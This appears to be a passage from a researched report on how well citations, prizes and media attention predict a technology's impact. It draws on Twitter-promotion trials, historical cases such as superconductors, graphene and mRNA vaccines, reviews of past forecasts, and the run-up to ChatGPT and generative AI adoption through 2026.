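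Social media is easier to study, because researchers can decide at random which papers to promote. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by 11 scientists with an average of about 15,000 Twitter followers each. Every month for ten months, each scientist received five new papers from one journal, tweeted about one chosen at random and ignored the other four, which produced 110 promoted papers and 440 controls.

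In the five journals that supplied data, the promoted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as the controls on the day of the tweet. Three years later, other people had also tweeted about them more than about the controls. The promoted papers had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but differences this size could easily have arisen by chance. Branch and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 330 to 770 promoted papers to detect them reliably, so the trial rules out a large effect on citations but not a small one.

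Other trials had similar results, including *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* and #TweetTheJournal, described in *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*.

| Trial | Papers | Promotion | Citations of promoted papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public health journal | 130 | Blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.11, against 3.65 for controls |
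| Heart journals | 694 | Twitter and a day of free access | 12% more, but a reanalysis found this could be chance |
| Headache journal | 48 | Press releases, news outlets and social media | 11–19% more, significant in two of three databases |
| Branch and colleagues | 550 | One tweet by a scientist | 7–12% more, not significant |
| Neurosurgery journal | 177 | One post from the journal's account | 5.35, against 7.09 for controls |
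| #TweetTheJournal | 162 | Twitter | Median of 1 in both groups |

A trial in thoracic surgery found a much larger effect, with citations rising in a year by 3.1 for promoted papers and 0.7 for controls. But an outside reanalysis found no benefit, and the two sides still disagree.

Papers that get more tweets also tend to get more citations. But tweeting about randomly chosen papers has little effect on their citations, so most of the link must come from papers that interest both the people who tweet and the researchers who cite. Tweets therefore mostly reflect recognition of good work and only slightly contribute to its success.

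A newspaper story brings a paper much more attention than a tweet. The average tweet in the trial by Branch and colleagues led only 18 people to click through to the paper, while the headache trial, which used press releases and news outlets, found one of the larger gains. Serious news coverage could therefore plausibly have an effect of 10% to 20%, though this estimate rests mainly on a trial of 48 papers. The 73% from the *Times* study is probably too high.

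None of these experiments involved technologies, investment or sales. Coverage might matter more for technologies, because companies need confidence in a technology before they build the infrastructure for it. But the hydrogen wave that Melton and colleagues studied failed despite the attention it received.

### When the difference matters

A forecaster can usually ignore whether a signal foresees impact or helps to cause it, as long as the signal keeps working as it did in the past. The distinction matters when people can buy the signal. A story that a company has paid for doesn't reflect an editor's judgment, so it can be linked to impact only through the effect of its publicity, which the Twitter trials suggest can be very small. The distinction also matters if prizes keep multiplying, because more awards will compete for the same scientists' attention and each will have less effect, while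 a careful jury's foresight will be as useful as before.

Nearly all the evidence that attention has an effect comes from papers, citations and patents. A forecaster who wants to predict sales or social benefit should therefore give little weight to the boost from a prize and ask mainly what the jury knew about the technology.

A funder that ignores the split can waste money. Suppose an agency gives grants to 100 topics that have just won prizes, and finds ten years later that they have produced 40% more papers than similar topics. The grants may not have caused the extra growth, because the topics that Jin and colleagues studied grew just as much without any increase in grants from the National Institutes of Health. The agency should compare its topics with other prizewinning topics that it didn't fund. It might also do more good in a neglected field, where no prize is drawing people in.

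A foundation could measure the split directly. If it had twice as many deserving finalists as awards, it could draw lots among them and keep the losers' names secret. In the example at the start of this section, the winners would succeed 12% of the time, the losing finalists 8% and everyone else 2%. But the foundation would need nearly 900 winners and as many losing finalists to have a good chance of detecting the difference between 12% and 8%. A prize with ten winners a year would take almost 90 years to reach that number, so the foundation would have to pool its results with those of other prizes or use a quicker measure, such as later patents.

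## Technologies that were overpraised or overlooked

Some heavily publicized inventions have had few uses, and some that changed industries attracted little notice at first. The table compares six technologies by citations and press coverage in their first ten years, Nobel Prizes, and later impact.

| Technology and starting date | Citations and papers in the first ten years | Press in the first ten years | Nobel Prize | Effect so far |
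| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-temperature superconductors, 1986 | Nearly 1,000 citations to the first paper in 18 months | Enormous | 1987 | Modest: mainly tape for special magnets |
| Graphene, 2004 | Thousands of papers | Heavy | 2010 | Modest: a market of about $100 million in 2022 |
| CRISPR gene editing, 2012 | Thousands of citations to the first paper | Heavy | 2020 | Large in research, small so far in medicine |
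| Shipping container, 1956 | Almost none | Mostly a business story | None | Very large: carries most manufactured goods traded by sea |
| Lithium-ion battery, 1980 | Known mainly to specialists | Little | 2019 | Very large: phones, laptops and electric cars |
| mRNA vaccines, 2005 | Respectable within a specialty | Little | 2023 | Very large: billions of Covid-19 doses |

### Three technologies with strong early signals

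Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, but only when cold enough. Before 1986 the useful ones needed liquid helium, which is expensive. That September, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM's Zurich laboratory reported signs of superconductivity at 35 kelvin (−238°C) in a copper oxide ceramic. Six months later another group reached 93 kelvin with a related compound, a temperature at which liquid nitrogen, a much cheaper coolant, can be used. By the end of March 1988 the Bednorz and Müller paper had nearly 1,000 citations (Pendlebury, 1988, *On The Crest Of A Superconductivity Tsunami*).

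The press moved just as fast. Time (1987) put superconductivity on its cover in May and wrote that cautious scientists were talking seriously about flying trains, practical electric cars and very cheap medical scanners. In July, President Ronald Reagan told 1,400 scientists and businessmen that the discoveries had brought them to "the threshold of a new age", according to Time's *Frenzied Hunt for the Right Stuff*. An Oklahoma Democrat quoted by Physics Today worried that the United States might "win the Nobel Prizes and lose the global markets". The Nobel Prize went that October to two Europeans, Bednorz and Müller, and for decades there was hardly any market for the new superconductors.

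Barth and Marx, in *Mapping High-Temperature Superconductors*, found about 65,000 articles and patents on the main family of compounds by 2006. Annual output peaked around 1989 and then fell by 70–80%, although the scientific literature as a whole roughly doubled over the period. But *Bridging Superconductors with UN Development Goals* (2024), which searched for papers on applications, reports 551 in 1997, 754 in 2015 and 1,026 in 2021. A forecaster who followed only the physics would have thought the subject was dying, though engineers were still working on it.

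The engineers' main problem was manufacturing, because the ceramics are brittle and a long wire carries a large current only if its crystals line up almost perfectly from end to end. *Commercial compact fusion triggered REBCO tape industry* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one solution, in which a laser vaporizes a block of the ceramic and the vapor settles as a thin film on a moving metal tape. The process sometimes has to stay stable for more than ten hours, and over half of the block is wasted.

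About 15 companies now make high-temperature superconducting tape, and together they can produce more than 5,000 km a year. Much of the new demand comes from companies developing compact fusion reactors, which need very strong magnets. One test reactor, SPARC, needs about 10,000 km of tape a third as wide, or roughly two-thirds of a year's world capacity. The tape costs $15–30 a metre and carries at least 200 amperes in a very strong magnetic field. At $20 a metre, carrying a thousand amperes one metre therefore costs up to $100. Zhao and colleagues say this has to fall to $50 in the near term, with a target of $10–20.

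Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, also led quickly to a Nobel Prize. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated it at the University of Manchester in 2004 by peeling layers off graphite with sticky tape, and won the physics prize in 2010. The European Union started a €1 billion research programme, the Graphene Flagship, in 2013. McKenzie writes in *Why graphene is finally coming good as the wonder material* that researchers have since filed thousands of patents and built hundreds of businesses, but he puts the 2022 market at about $100 million, a tenth of what the Flagship cost.

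McKenzie is optimistic and quotes an industry roadmap's estimate that graphene applications could be worth $5.5 billion by 2027. At the roadmap's growth rate of 20–30% a year, $100 million would grow to only $250–370 million by then. The $5.5 billion may include the full value of products that contain a little graphene.

RISE, a Swedish research institute, blames the difficulty and expense of making high-quality graphene on a commercial scale. Rival technologies also improved. In 2011 McKenzie attended a workshop on using graphene to cool LED lamps, which at the time gave off more heat than light. By 2020 the lamps had become so efficient that cooling was no longer much of a problem.

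Graphene has so far not matched its early publicity, but there are reasons for patience. Andrea Ferrari, who directs the Cambridge Graphene Centre, said in Scientific American's *Graphene* that it had progressed faster than comparable materials and that the early research was mostly fundamental physics. Silicon Republic's *Graphene at 20* adds that people may own a car, phone or golf club containing graphene without knowing it, so its use is easy to underestimate.

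CRISPR gene editing had equally strong early signals and has had a much larger effect. In 2012 a team led by Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna showed that researchers could direct a bacterial enzyme to cut DNA at a chosen place. Charpentier and Doudna each won a $3 million Breakthrough Prize in 2014, and the journal *Science* named the technique its breakthrough of the year in 2015.

CRISPR spread quickly because it was cheap and solved a problem that laboratories already had. Earlier gene-editing tools needed a newly designed protein for every target, but with CRISPR a biologist only has to order a short piece of RNA that matches the target. Medical use has spread much more slowly. British regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for two inherited blood disorders, in November 2023, and it costs $2.2 million per patient in the United States.

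CRISPR counts as a quick success only if measured from 2012. Japanese researchers noticed the odd repeated DNA sequences behind it in 1987. Several leading journals rejected Francisco Mojica's paper proposing that the sequences were part of a bacterial immune system before it appeared in 2005. Measured from 1987 or 2005, CRISPR would count as an overlooked technology (or a sleeping beauty).

### Three technologies with weak early signals

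On 26 April 1956 the American trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 metal boxes by ship from Newark to Houston. According to Marc Levinson's history *The Box*, loading loose cargo cost $5.83 a ton at the time, while loading McLean's ship cost less than 16 cents a ton. A saving of 97% was visible on the first voyage, which is a good argument for watching costs. (Loading was only part of the cost of moving goods from door to door, so the total saving was much smaller.)

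Citations and prizes would have been almost no help in forecasting the impact of container shipping. Railways and shipping lines had carried goods in boxes for decades, so there was no discovery to publish. McLean's company held a patent on the corner fittings that lock the boxes together but gave up its rights in 1963 so that the industry could agree on a standard. Ports also had to buy cranes, and dockworkers' unions had to accept fewer jobs. Regular container services across the Atlantic began only in 1966, so even after ten years most of the impact was still to come.

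Stanley Whittingham, then at Exxon, described a rechargeable lithium battery in *Science* in 1976, but Exxon later abandoned the project. In 1980 John Goodenough's group at Oxford found a much better material for the positive electrode, and the university declined to patent it. Akira Yoshino built a safer prototype in Japan in 1985, and Sony put the lithium-ion battery on sale in 1991. Goodenough won the Japan Prize in 2001, when lithium-ion batteries were already common in portable electronics.

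In 1987, *Time* suggested that superconductors might lead to practical electric cars. Akira Yoshino had built a prototype lithium-ion battery two years earlier, and that type of battery later made electric cars practical. A forecaster who relied on the 1987 headlines would have correctly predicted practical electric cars but credited the wrong technology.

The idea of mRNA vaccines goes back to 1988, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. These vaccines give cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system then learns to recognize. At first the body reacted too strongly to the foreign mRNA. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to modify the mRNA to avoid that reaction.

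Academia Europaea's *Karikó Katalin*, a list of her publications, gives the 2005 paper 995 citations. The list is undated but includes a paper from 2011, so the total took at least six years to build up, whereas the superconductor paper reached almost the same number in 18 months. Still, it is a little unfair to call the 2005 paper's signal weak, because hundreds of citations are a sign of solid interest among specialists, though not that the work would matter to billions of people.

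Investors noticed mRNA well before the major prize juries did. BioNTech was in business by 2008 and Moderna by 2010, and in 2018 Moderna raised about $600 million in the largest stock market launch by a biotechnology company up to that time. The Nobel Prize came in 2023, almost three years after the first Covid-19 vaccines. The Institute for Progress says much of the groundwork was ready years before the pandemic. The technology had lacked a buyer with an urgent need until governments became one in 2020.

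### Manufacture, cost and demand

The two technologies that won Nobel Prizes fastest have had the smallest effect outside science. Superconductors won after one year and graphene after six, while mRNA took 18 and the lithium-ion battery 39. Both quick prizes were in physics, where the committee can honor a surprising discovery even if it has no known use. Such a prize is good evidence that the physics is important, but little evidence of whether a factory can make the material cheaply.

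For the same reason, it helps to ask who would buy the first expensive version. Makers of video cameras and laptops would pay extra for a lighter battery, and their orders funded the factories that later made batteries cheap enough for cars. Superconducting cable had to compete with copper, which was cheap and worked well enough for most purposes. Fusion companies are among the first customers who need something better than copper.

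The established rival also keeps improving, as with the LED lamps. Another example, from an undated MIT Technology Review column on old technology predictions, is gallium arsenide, which the press promoted for years as a faster replacement for silicon in computer chips. But it was expensive, and computer buyers were used to falling prices. It ended up in chips for mobile phones, where its speed was worth the money. The forecasters were right about its performance but misjudged its market, much as Rosenberg's inventors misjudged the uses of their own work.

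How well citations and prizes predict impact also depends on the field. Physics and biology have many papers and famous prizes. Shipping has no large research literature or Nobel Prize, so a better way of organizing freight may leave no trace in any database a forecaster would search. A lack of citations is therefore a bad sign for a new gene-editing method but means very little for a new way of loading ships.

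### How often forecasters were right

Only one of the three technologies with strong early signals has had a large effect so far, compared with all three of those with weak signals. But these six cases were chosen with hindsight, so they don't show that neglected technologies are more likely to have a large effect. Adding other famous cases of neglect, such as neural networks, would make this bias worse. To find out how often attention and expert enthusiasm mislead, researchers need predictions recorded before the outcome was known.

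Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor in New York, collected technology forecasts from magazines, newspapers and corporate studies for his 1989 book *Megamistakes*. About 20% proved accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book. In an earlier article, Schnaars and Conrad Berenson found that fewer than one in four forecasts came true, according to *No Alternative To Megamistakes?* by Influencer Relations. Many of these forecasts appeared in the business press, so 20% is a rough estimate of how often optimistic coverage proves right.

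Many failed forecasts were wrong about customers. AT&T developed a telephone with a screen, the Picturephone, and a 1969 study for the company predicted that Americans would have 3 million of them by 1985. *Quote dump for Megamistakes* reproduces Schnaars's explanation for its failure, which is that callers found it amusing but had little need to see each other, and that it cost far more than an ordinary telephone. Fax machines also sold more slowly than predicted. In 1968, when businesses were using only 4,000 of them, one executive expected sales to reach 500,000 within a few years. Sales in 1987 were nearly 300,000, after prices had fallen and the machines had become much faster.

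Schnaars was judging forecasts as a guide to investment, and for that purpose being 20 years early is as bad as being wrong. A forecast that comes true late still counts when judging eventual impact. *How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes*, written 25 years after the book, points out that several of the technologies the book counted as failures had since succeeded in a similar form. Video calls and smartphones now do what the Picturephone and the "computerphone" were supposed to do. The share of these forecasts that eventually came true is therefore higher than 20%.

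The best-known list of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It names 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as correct if its average rating was in the top two grades.

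A panel judged about 45% of the forecasts correct. The best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The futurist Andy Hines wondered why the panel's figure was so much lower than those in other reviews, so he graded the list again, deliberately strictly. He found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% were close. Because the two separate gradings agree so well, the panel's figure is fairly reliable, despite some vague wording in the forecasts.

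It is harder to say whether 45% is good, because there is no baseline. Muehlhauser (2016) notes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations seemed. Kahn and Wiener were clearly overconfident, though. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, about twice the share that came true. They also listed 25 innovations that they considered less likely, and scoring those in the same way would be a useful test. If they came true almost as often, Kahn and Wiener were poor judges of which innovations were likely.

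Accuracy varied a lot between fields. Albright divided the list into nine fields, and about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the others. The economist John Kay similarly thought the 1967 forecasts predicted far too much change everywhere except in electronics. Schnaars also found that computing was the one industry where very optimistic forecasts regularly came true.

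Albright's explanation is that computing's capabilities were already rising and its costs falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters had a reliable trend to extend. Schnaars likewise argued that the consistency of change matters more than its speed. Both arguments support using measured performance and cost as predictors, but the evidence is not fully independent, because Schnaars's sources included *The Year 2000* and all three judged roughly the same decades. They also identified computing as the exception after it had succeeded. A stricter test would be to pick fields with steady trends today and see whether forecasts for them are more accurate than forecasts for other fields.

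Japan has the longest record of surveying experts on when particular advances will happen. Its government has done so about every five years since 1971, using the Delphi method, in which each expert answers, sees a summary of everyone's answers, and can then revise their own. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of the advances in the first five surveys had at least partly happened by the time of the ninth.

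Counting partly realized forecasts makes a big difference to that result. IFENG's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the assessments made about 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
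| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of forecasts that were fully realized fell from each survey to the next, but the share that were at least partly realized did not decline in this way. Either the experts became worse at forecasting or the questions and the grading became harder. Yokoo says that later surveys covered more fundamental science, so the questions did change.

Yokoo also found that technical difficulty was the most common reason overall why some of the advances never happened. For example, the 1992 survey expected industrial products to use room-temperature superconductors by 2008, but technical difficulty prevented this. Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport and construction, while in communications a different technology often achieved the same goal first. Information technology again had a high share of fully realized forecasts, and transport and energy did badly.

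Advances that experts rated as less important usually came true less often. This may mean that expert opinion contains useful information about the future. But the government may also have put more money into the advances rated as important, in which case the surveys helped make those advances happen.

The Delphi method can also miss breakthroughs. In the sixth survey, experts expected scientists to clone livestock from adult cells by 2015. Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo blames the method, because reporting the middle of the range of opinions leaves out the few people who expect something sooner.

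None of these reviews recorded citations or prizes, so they test only how well expert and press optimism predicted impact. They also can't measure what share of high-impact technologies was predicted, because a list of predictions leaves out the technologies nobody predicted.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technological change. The 1987 prediction that superconducting ceramics would work in liquid nitrogen was about the technology itself and was right, while the prediction of flying trains was about its effects.

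## What the signals said about artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) has attracted prizes, citations and media attention, but these signals came decades apart and often pointed to different technologies. To compare how early the signals came, a forecaster needs a date when the impact became clear. For language models, which are programs trained to predict and write text, a reasonable choice is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Within a year, 100 million people were using it every week.

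### Press coverage since 1958

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple artificial neurons). The *New York Times* wrote the next day that the Navy expected the machine to eventually walk, talk, see, write and be conscious. After 50 attempts, it had learned only to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right.

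Interest collapsed in the 1970s. In 1969 the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections can't learn some very simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had not delivered what its researchers promised, and Britain withdrew most of its funding. Journalists and investors returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. In 1987 the market for the specialized computers that ran many of these systems collapsed, because cheaper ordinary computers had caught up. Many companies also found the rules expensive to maintain.

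Media coverage of artificial intelligence in 1958 and the early 1980s was not followed by large impact within 20 years. The 1958 coverage looks much better over 65 years, because neural networks can now produce speech, recognize images and write text. A lack of headlines was also a poor guide to eventual impact. Neural networks spent decades as a minority interest that most of the field had given up on, as Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*.

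The press was writing about language models more than two years before ChatGPT. OpenAI made headlines in February 2019 by holding back the full version of its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and in September 2020 the *Guardian* published an essay that editors had assembled from the output of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. But the press also wrote a lot about blockchain and driverless cars in those years, and readers had no obvious way to tell which of the three would spread first.

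The surge of attention after ChatGPT's release came too late to count as early warning. It differed from earlier surges because readers could test the claims themselves, whereas in 1958 hardly anyone outside the Navy's demonstration could have judged the perceptron from experience. The University of St Andrews' *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (2026) describes a study by Anna Brattstrom and Hassan Hamadi of 200,000 posts on X from the chatbot's first five months. Some users called ChatGPT nonsense and others called it revolutionary, and the researchers concluded that the reaction didn't follow the usual pattern of hype.

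### When citations would have raised the alarm

Neural networks came back into favor with AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described it in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. A forecaster could have missed its effect on the literature, depending on the measure. Lu and colleagues took the ten most distinctive words in the abstract of each of 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They calculated how unevenly the field's attention was spread over these words each year, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. AlexNet had no visible effect on this figure, which stayed near 0.26 until 2017 and then rose to 0.33 by 2025.

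A second measure, the share of nouns new to the field, jumped after AlexNet and again after 2017. But Lu and colleagues count a noun only after it has appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, so a forecaster would have had to wait for the second year's papers.

They attribute the 2017 break to the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It compares all the words in a passage with one another at once instead of reading them in order, which makes it much faster to train. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer and was posted online on 12 June 2017. That was too late to influence many of that year's publications, so if the rise began in 2017, the earlier spread of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) probably started it.

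In 2018 OpenAI built GPT and Google built BERT, both language models based on the transformer. A forecaster who checked every few months which recent papers were most cited for their age would probably have noticed the transformer paper, "Attention Is All You Need", by 2019, three years or more before ChatGPT. The three-year citation window that Poege and colleagues used would have ended in June 2020, a few weeks after OpenAI published GPT-3.

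Software that detects citation bursts, periods when citations to a paper rise abruptly, would have taken longer to give a signal. *What fifty-one years of Linguistics and Artificial Intelligence research tell us* (2024) used this method on citations in papers that combine the two subjects. The transformer paper had the strongest burst, but it started only in 2021, and the software dated its end to 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The entry for AlexNet is even more misleading, because it refers to a 2017 reprint whose burst began in 2018, six years after the original was published.

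By 2023, nobody needed citations as an early warning of the transformer's impact. Papers published that year cited the transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, between 9,395 and 19,348 times, depending on the database, according to a 2025 feature in Nature. Wikipedia's article on the paper puts the total at more than 173,000 as of 2025, and the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars* reports that it ranks seventh among the most cited papers of this century.

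Searching by keyword would have been worse than following the original Transformer paper. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) plotted citations to papers on "Transformer" and found no relation to the technology's history, even after excluding everything before 2017. This is probably because the search included unrelated papers, such as those on electrical transformers, which engineers have been writing about for more than a century.

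Citation counts were also high for work that has mattered less outside research. A 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to spot the fakes, has more than 105,000 citations, according to Scientific American. These networks were the leading way to generate images for several years, until another method, diffusion, largely replaced them. The paper cited most in 2023, with up to 33,339 citations, was about recognizing images, though it also contributed to language models because transformers use the shortcut connections it introduced. A forecaster could have inferred from high citation counts that neural networks were important, but not that a chatbot would be the first product to reach hundreds of millions of people.

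Lu and colleagues conclude that neither citation data nor peer review reliably shows which research will start the next wave. This is an informed judgment rather than a result, because their study measured how the whole field changed and didn't test forecasts of individual papers. In their data, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, and more than half of the 918,862 moves researchers made between subfields were into AI. A typical AI paper can therefore collect more citations today just because more people are writing about AI, which makes raw citation counts hard to interpret.

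### Prizes, from best papers to Nobels

The transformer paper won no best-paper award. The conference that published it in December 2017, now called NeurIPS, gave its three awards to papers on strategy in games such as poker, on a statistical way of training models, and on a test of how well a model fits data.

Three years later the same conference again gave three awards, one of them to the GPT-3 paper. Synced (2020) reports that the conference had received 9,467 submissions, so the judges picked about one in 3,000. The other two winners, on game theory and on approximating large matrices, have had little effect outside research. Over the two years, one of the six awards went to a paper that changed an industry. The judges did far better than random selection would have, but they passed over the more important of the two language papers.

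The 2020 judges had help that the 2017 judges lacked. GPT-3 had been public for six months by the time of the award, programmers had posted hundreds of demonstrations, and newspapers had written about it. A forecaster who had followed the demonstrations learned little from the prize. Such awards may also tell forecasters less now than they used to. Reviewers at 45 conferences and similar venues rated their own confidence at 3.9 out of 5 in 2017 and 2.9 in 2025, according to Lu and colleagues. (Less confident reviewers aren't necessarily less accurate, and the change may partly reflect more candid answers.)

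On 27 March 2019, the Association for Computing Machinery announced that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had won the 2018 Turing Award for making neural networks "a critical component of computing". Phones already used neural networks to recognize speech and translate text, so the award was a late signal of deep learning's impact. It was an early signal for language models, coming more than three and a half years before ChatGPT, though it did not single them out.

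Both Nobel Prizes for AI work came in October 2024. The physics prize, announced on the 8th, went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks from the 1980s. The chemistry prize was announced the next day. Half went to David Baker for designing new proteins, and the other half to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The prize came only four years after AlphaFold matched laboratory experiments for many proteins in a blind contest, but biologists who had read the contest results knew what it could do by the end of 2020.

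### Ability and use on the same timeline

The table lists the signals by date, along with measures of what the systems could do and how many people used them.

| Date | Event | Type | Distance from ChatGPT's launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 1958 | Newspapers report on the perceptron | Press | 64 years before |
| October 2012 | AlexNet wins an image recognition contest | Ability | 10 years before |
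| June 2017 | The transformer sets a translation record | Ability | 5½ years before |
| March 2019 | Turing Award for deep learning | Prize | 3 years 8 months before |
| January 2020 | OpenAI publishes a trend for language models | Ability | 2 years 10 months before |
| June 2020 | The transformer paper's first three years of citations are complete | Citations | 2 years 5 months before |
| September 2020 | GPT-3 essay in the *Guardian* | Press | 2 years 3 months before |
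| December 2020 | Best-paper award for GPT-3 | Prize | 2 years before |
| November 2023 | ChatGPT has 100 million weekly users | Use | 11 months after |
| October 2024 | Two Nobel Prizes | Prize | 1 year 10 months after |
| September 2026 | OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users | Use | 3 years 10 months after |

Measured ability gave the longest notice, apart from the perceptron stories, which came far too early to be useful. In 2012 AlexNet left the right category out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning error had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, so the break in the trend was obvious as soon as the results came out. Over the next three years the winning error fell to 11.7%, 6.7% and 3.6%, an average drop of about 38% a year.

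The transformer's first results were much less dramatic. It scored 28.4 on a 100-point scale that compares machine translations with human ones, about two points better than the best earlier systems. Perhaps more importantly, it needed only a small fraction of the computation to train. Someone tracking only translation scores would have seen a good year for translation and missed the transformer's wider uses.

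In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, gave forecasters their first trend to extend. It reported that, across models of different sizes, each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error in predicting the next word by about 11%. The relationship held over many orders of magnitude, so it was reasonable to expect that still larger models would do better. Forecasters could not tell from the trend what a model with a given error would be able to do, or whether anyone would pay for it.

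Demonstrations of ability have produced false alarms as well. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but IBM announced the sale of most of its Watson health business in 2022. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, a great research achievement that created no large market. Each was a single result on one task, whereas the image contest and the scaling law gave forecasters a series of measurements. The scaling law also covered a skill that many products could use.

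### The predicted trough

Gartner's hype cycle gives a testable account of AI since 2022. According to Pragmatic Coders' *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype*, foundation models, which are large models that companies adapt to many tasks, were near the peak in 2022, and generative AI reached it in 2023. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a talk apparently from 2024, placed generative AI past the peak. Ash Center's *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* went further and described a bubble that was already deflating. In an article about AI losing its hype, *The Economist* estimated that about six in ten technologies in the hype cycle's trough never recover.

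In June 2025 Gartner moved generative AI toward the trough of disillusionment. As evidence, the firm reported that companies spent an average of $1.9 million on generative AI projects in 2024, yet fewer than 30% of AI leaders said their chief executives were happy with the return (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough*, 2025). BigDATAwire (2025) adds that only 43% of organizations considered their data ready for AI.

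Use kept growing. The figures through October 2025 come from Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) and Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*, the February 2026 figure comes from CTV News, and the last comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

| Date | Weekly users |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | 100 million (ChatGPT) |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million (ChatGPT) |
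| August 2025 | 700 million (ChatGPT) |
| October 2025 | Over 800 million (ChatGPT) |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million (ChatGPT) |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion (all OpenAI products) |

ChatGPT gained 400 million weekly users in an eleven-month period during which Gartner placed generative AI in the "trough of disillusionment". Growth slowed from roughly 50 million users a month in mid-2025 to about 20 million a month over the following winter, and CTV News reports that competition delayed OpenAI's billion-user milestone. But some of the users ChatGPT did not gain had presumably gone to other chatbots.

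The amount of text that outside developers ran through OpenAI's models grew even faster than the number of users, from 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute in 2023 to 6 billion in October 2025. OpenAI later reported more than 15 billion a minute and said businesses accounted for over 40% of its revenue.

*Unveiling the Generative AI boom* (Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez, 2026) tested the trough claim with public data on five indicators: venture capital investment, new start-ups, website traffic, Google searches and media coverage. If people were losing faith in generative AI, all five should have fallen. Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works, reports in its summary *Has the AI hype peaked?* that media attention went up and down but the indicators grew strongly overall. Website traffic dipped between May and September 2023, which the researchers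 think may reflect university holidays.

They describe the study as exploratory, but more data wouldn't fix one of its weaknesses. Searches, coverage and venture capital rise during hype, so strong growth in them could also mean that a technology is approaching a peak of hype. Website traffic is better evidence, because people tend to stop visiting a tool that doesn't help them.

Spending on AI is also an uncertain guide to its eventual impact. Kitson (2026), in *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*, reports a forecast of $2.7 trillion, which implies about $1.8 trillion in 2025. Much of the demand is for servers, chips and other infrastructure, and Gartner notes that memory has become more expensive, so part of the increase may be higher prices. Companies building data centers are betting on future customers, and railway and telecoms investors have lost money on similar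 bets.

Gartner (2026) published its latest AI chart on 1 October. The accompanying summary describes strong investment with uneven results, but does not give generative AI's position on the curve. It reports that customers' worries have moved from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and worth the money. Only 17% of organizations have deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), while more than 60% expect to within two years. Gartner also expects companies to cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. In a separate survey, Gartner found that only 22% of organizations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach.

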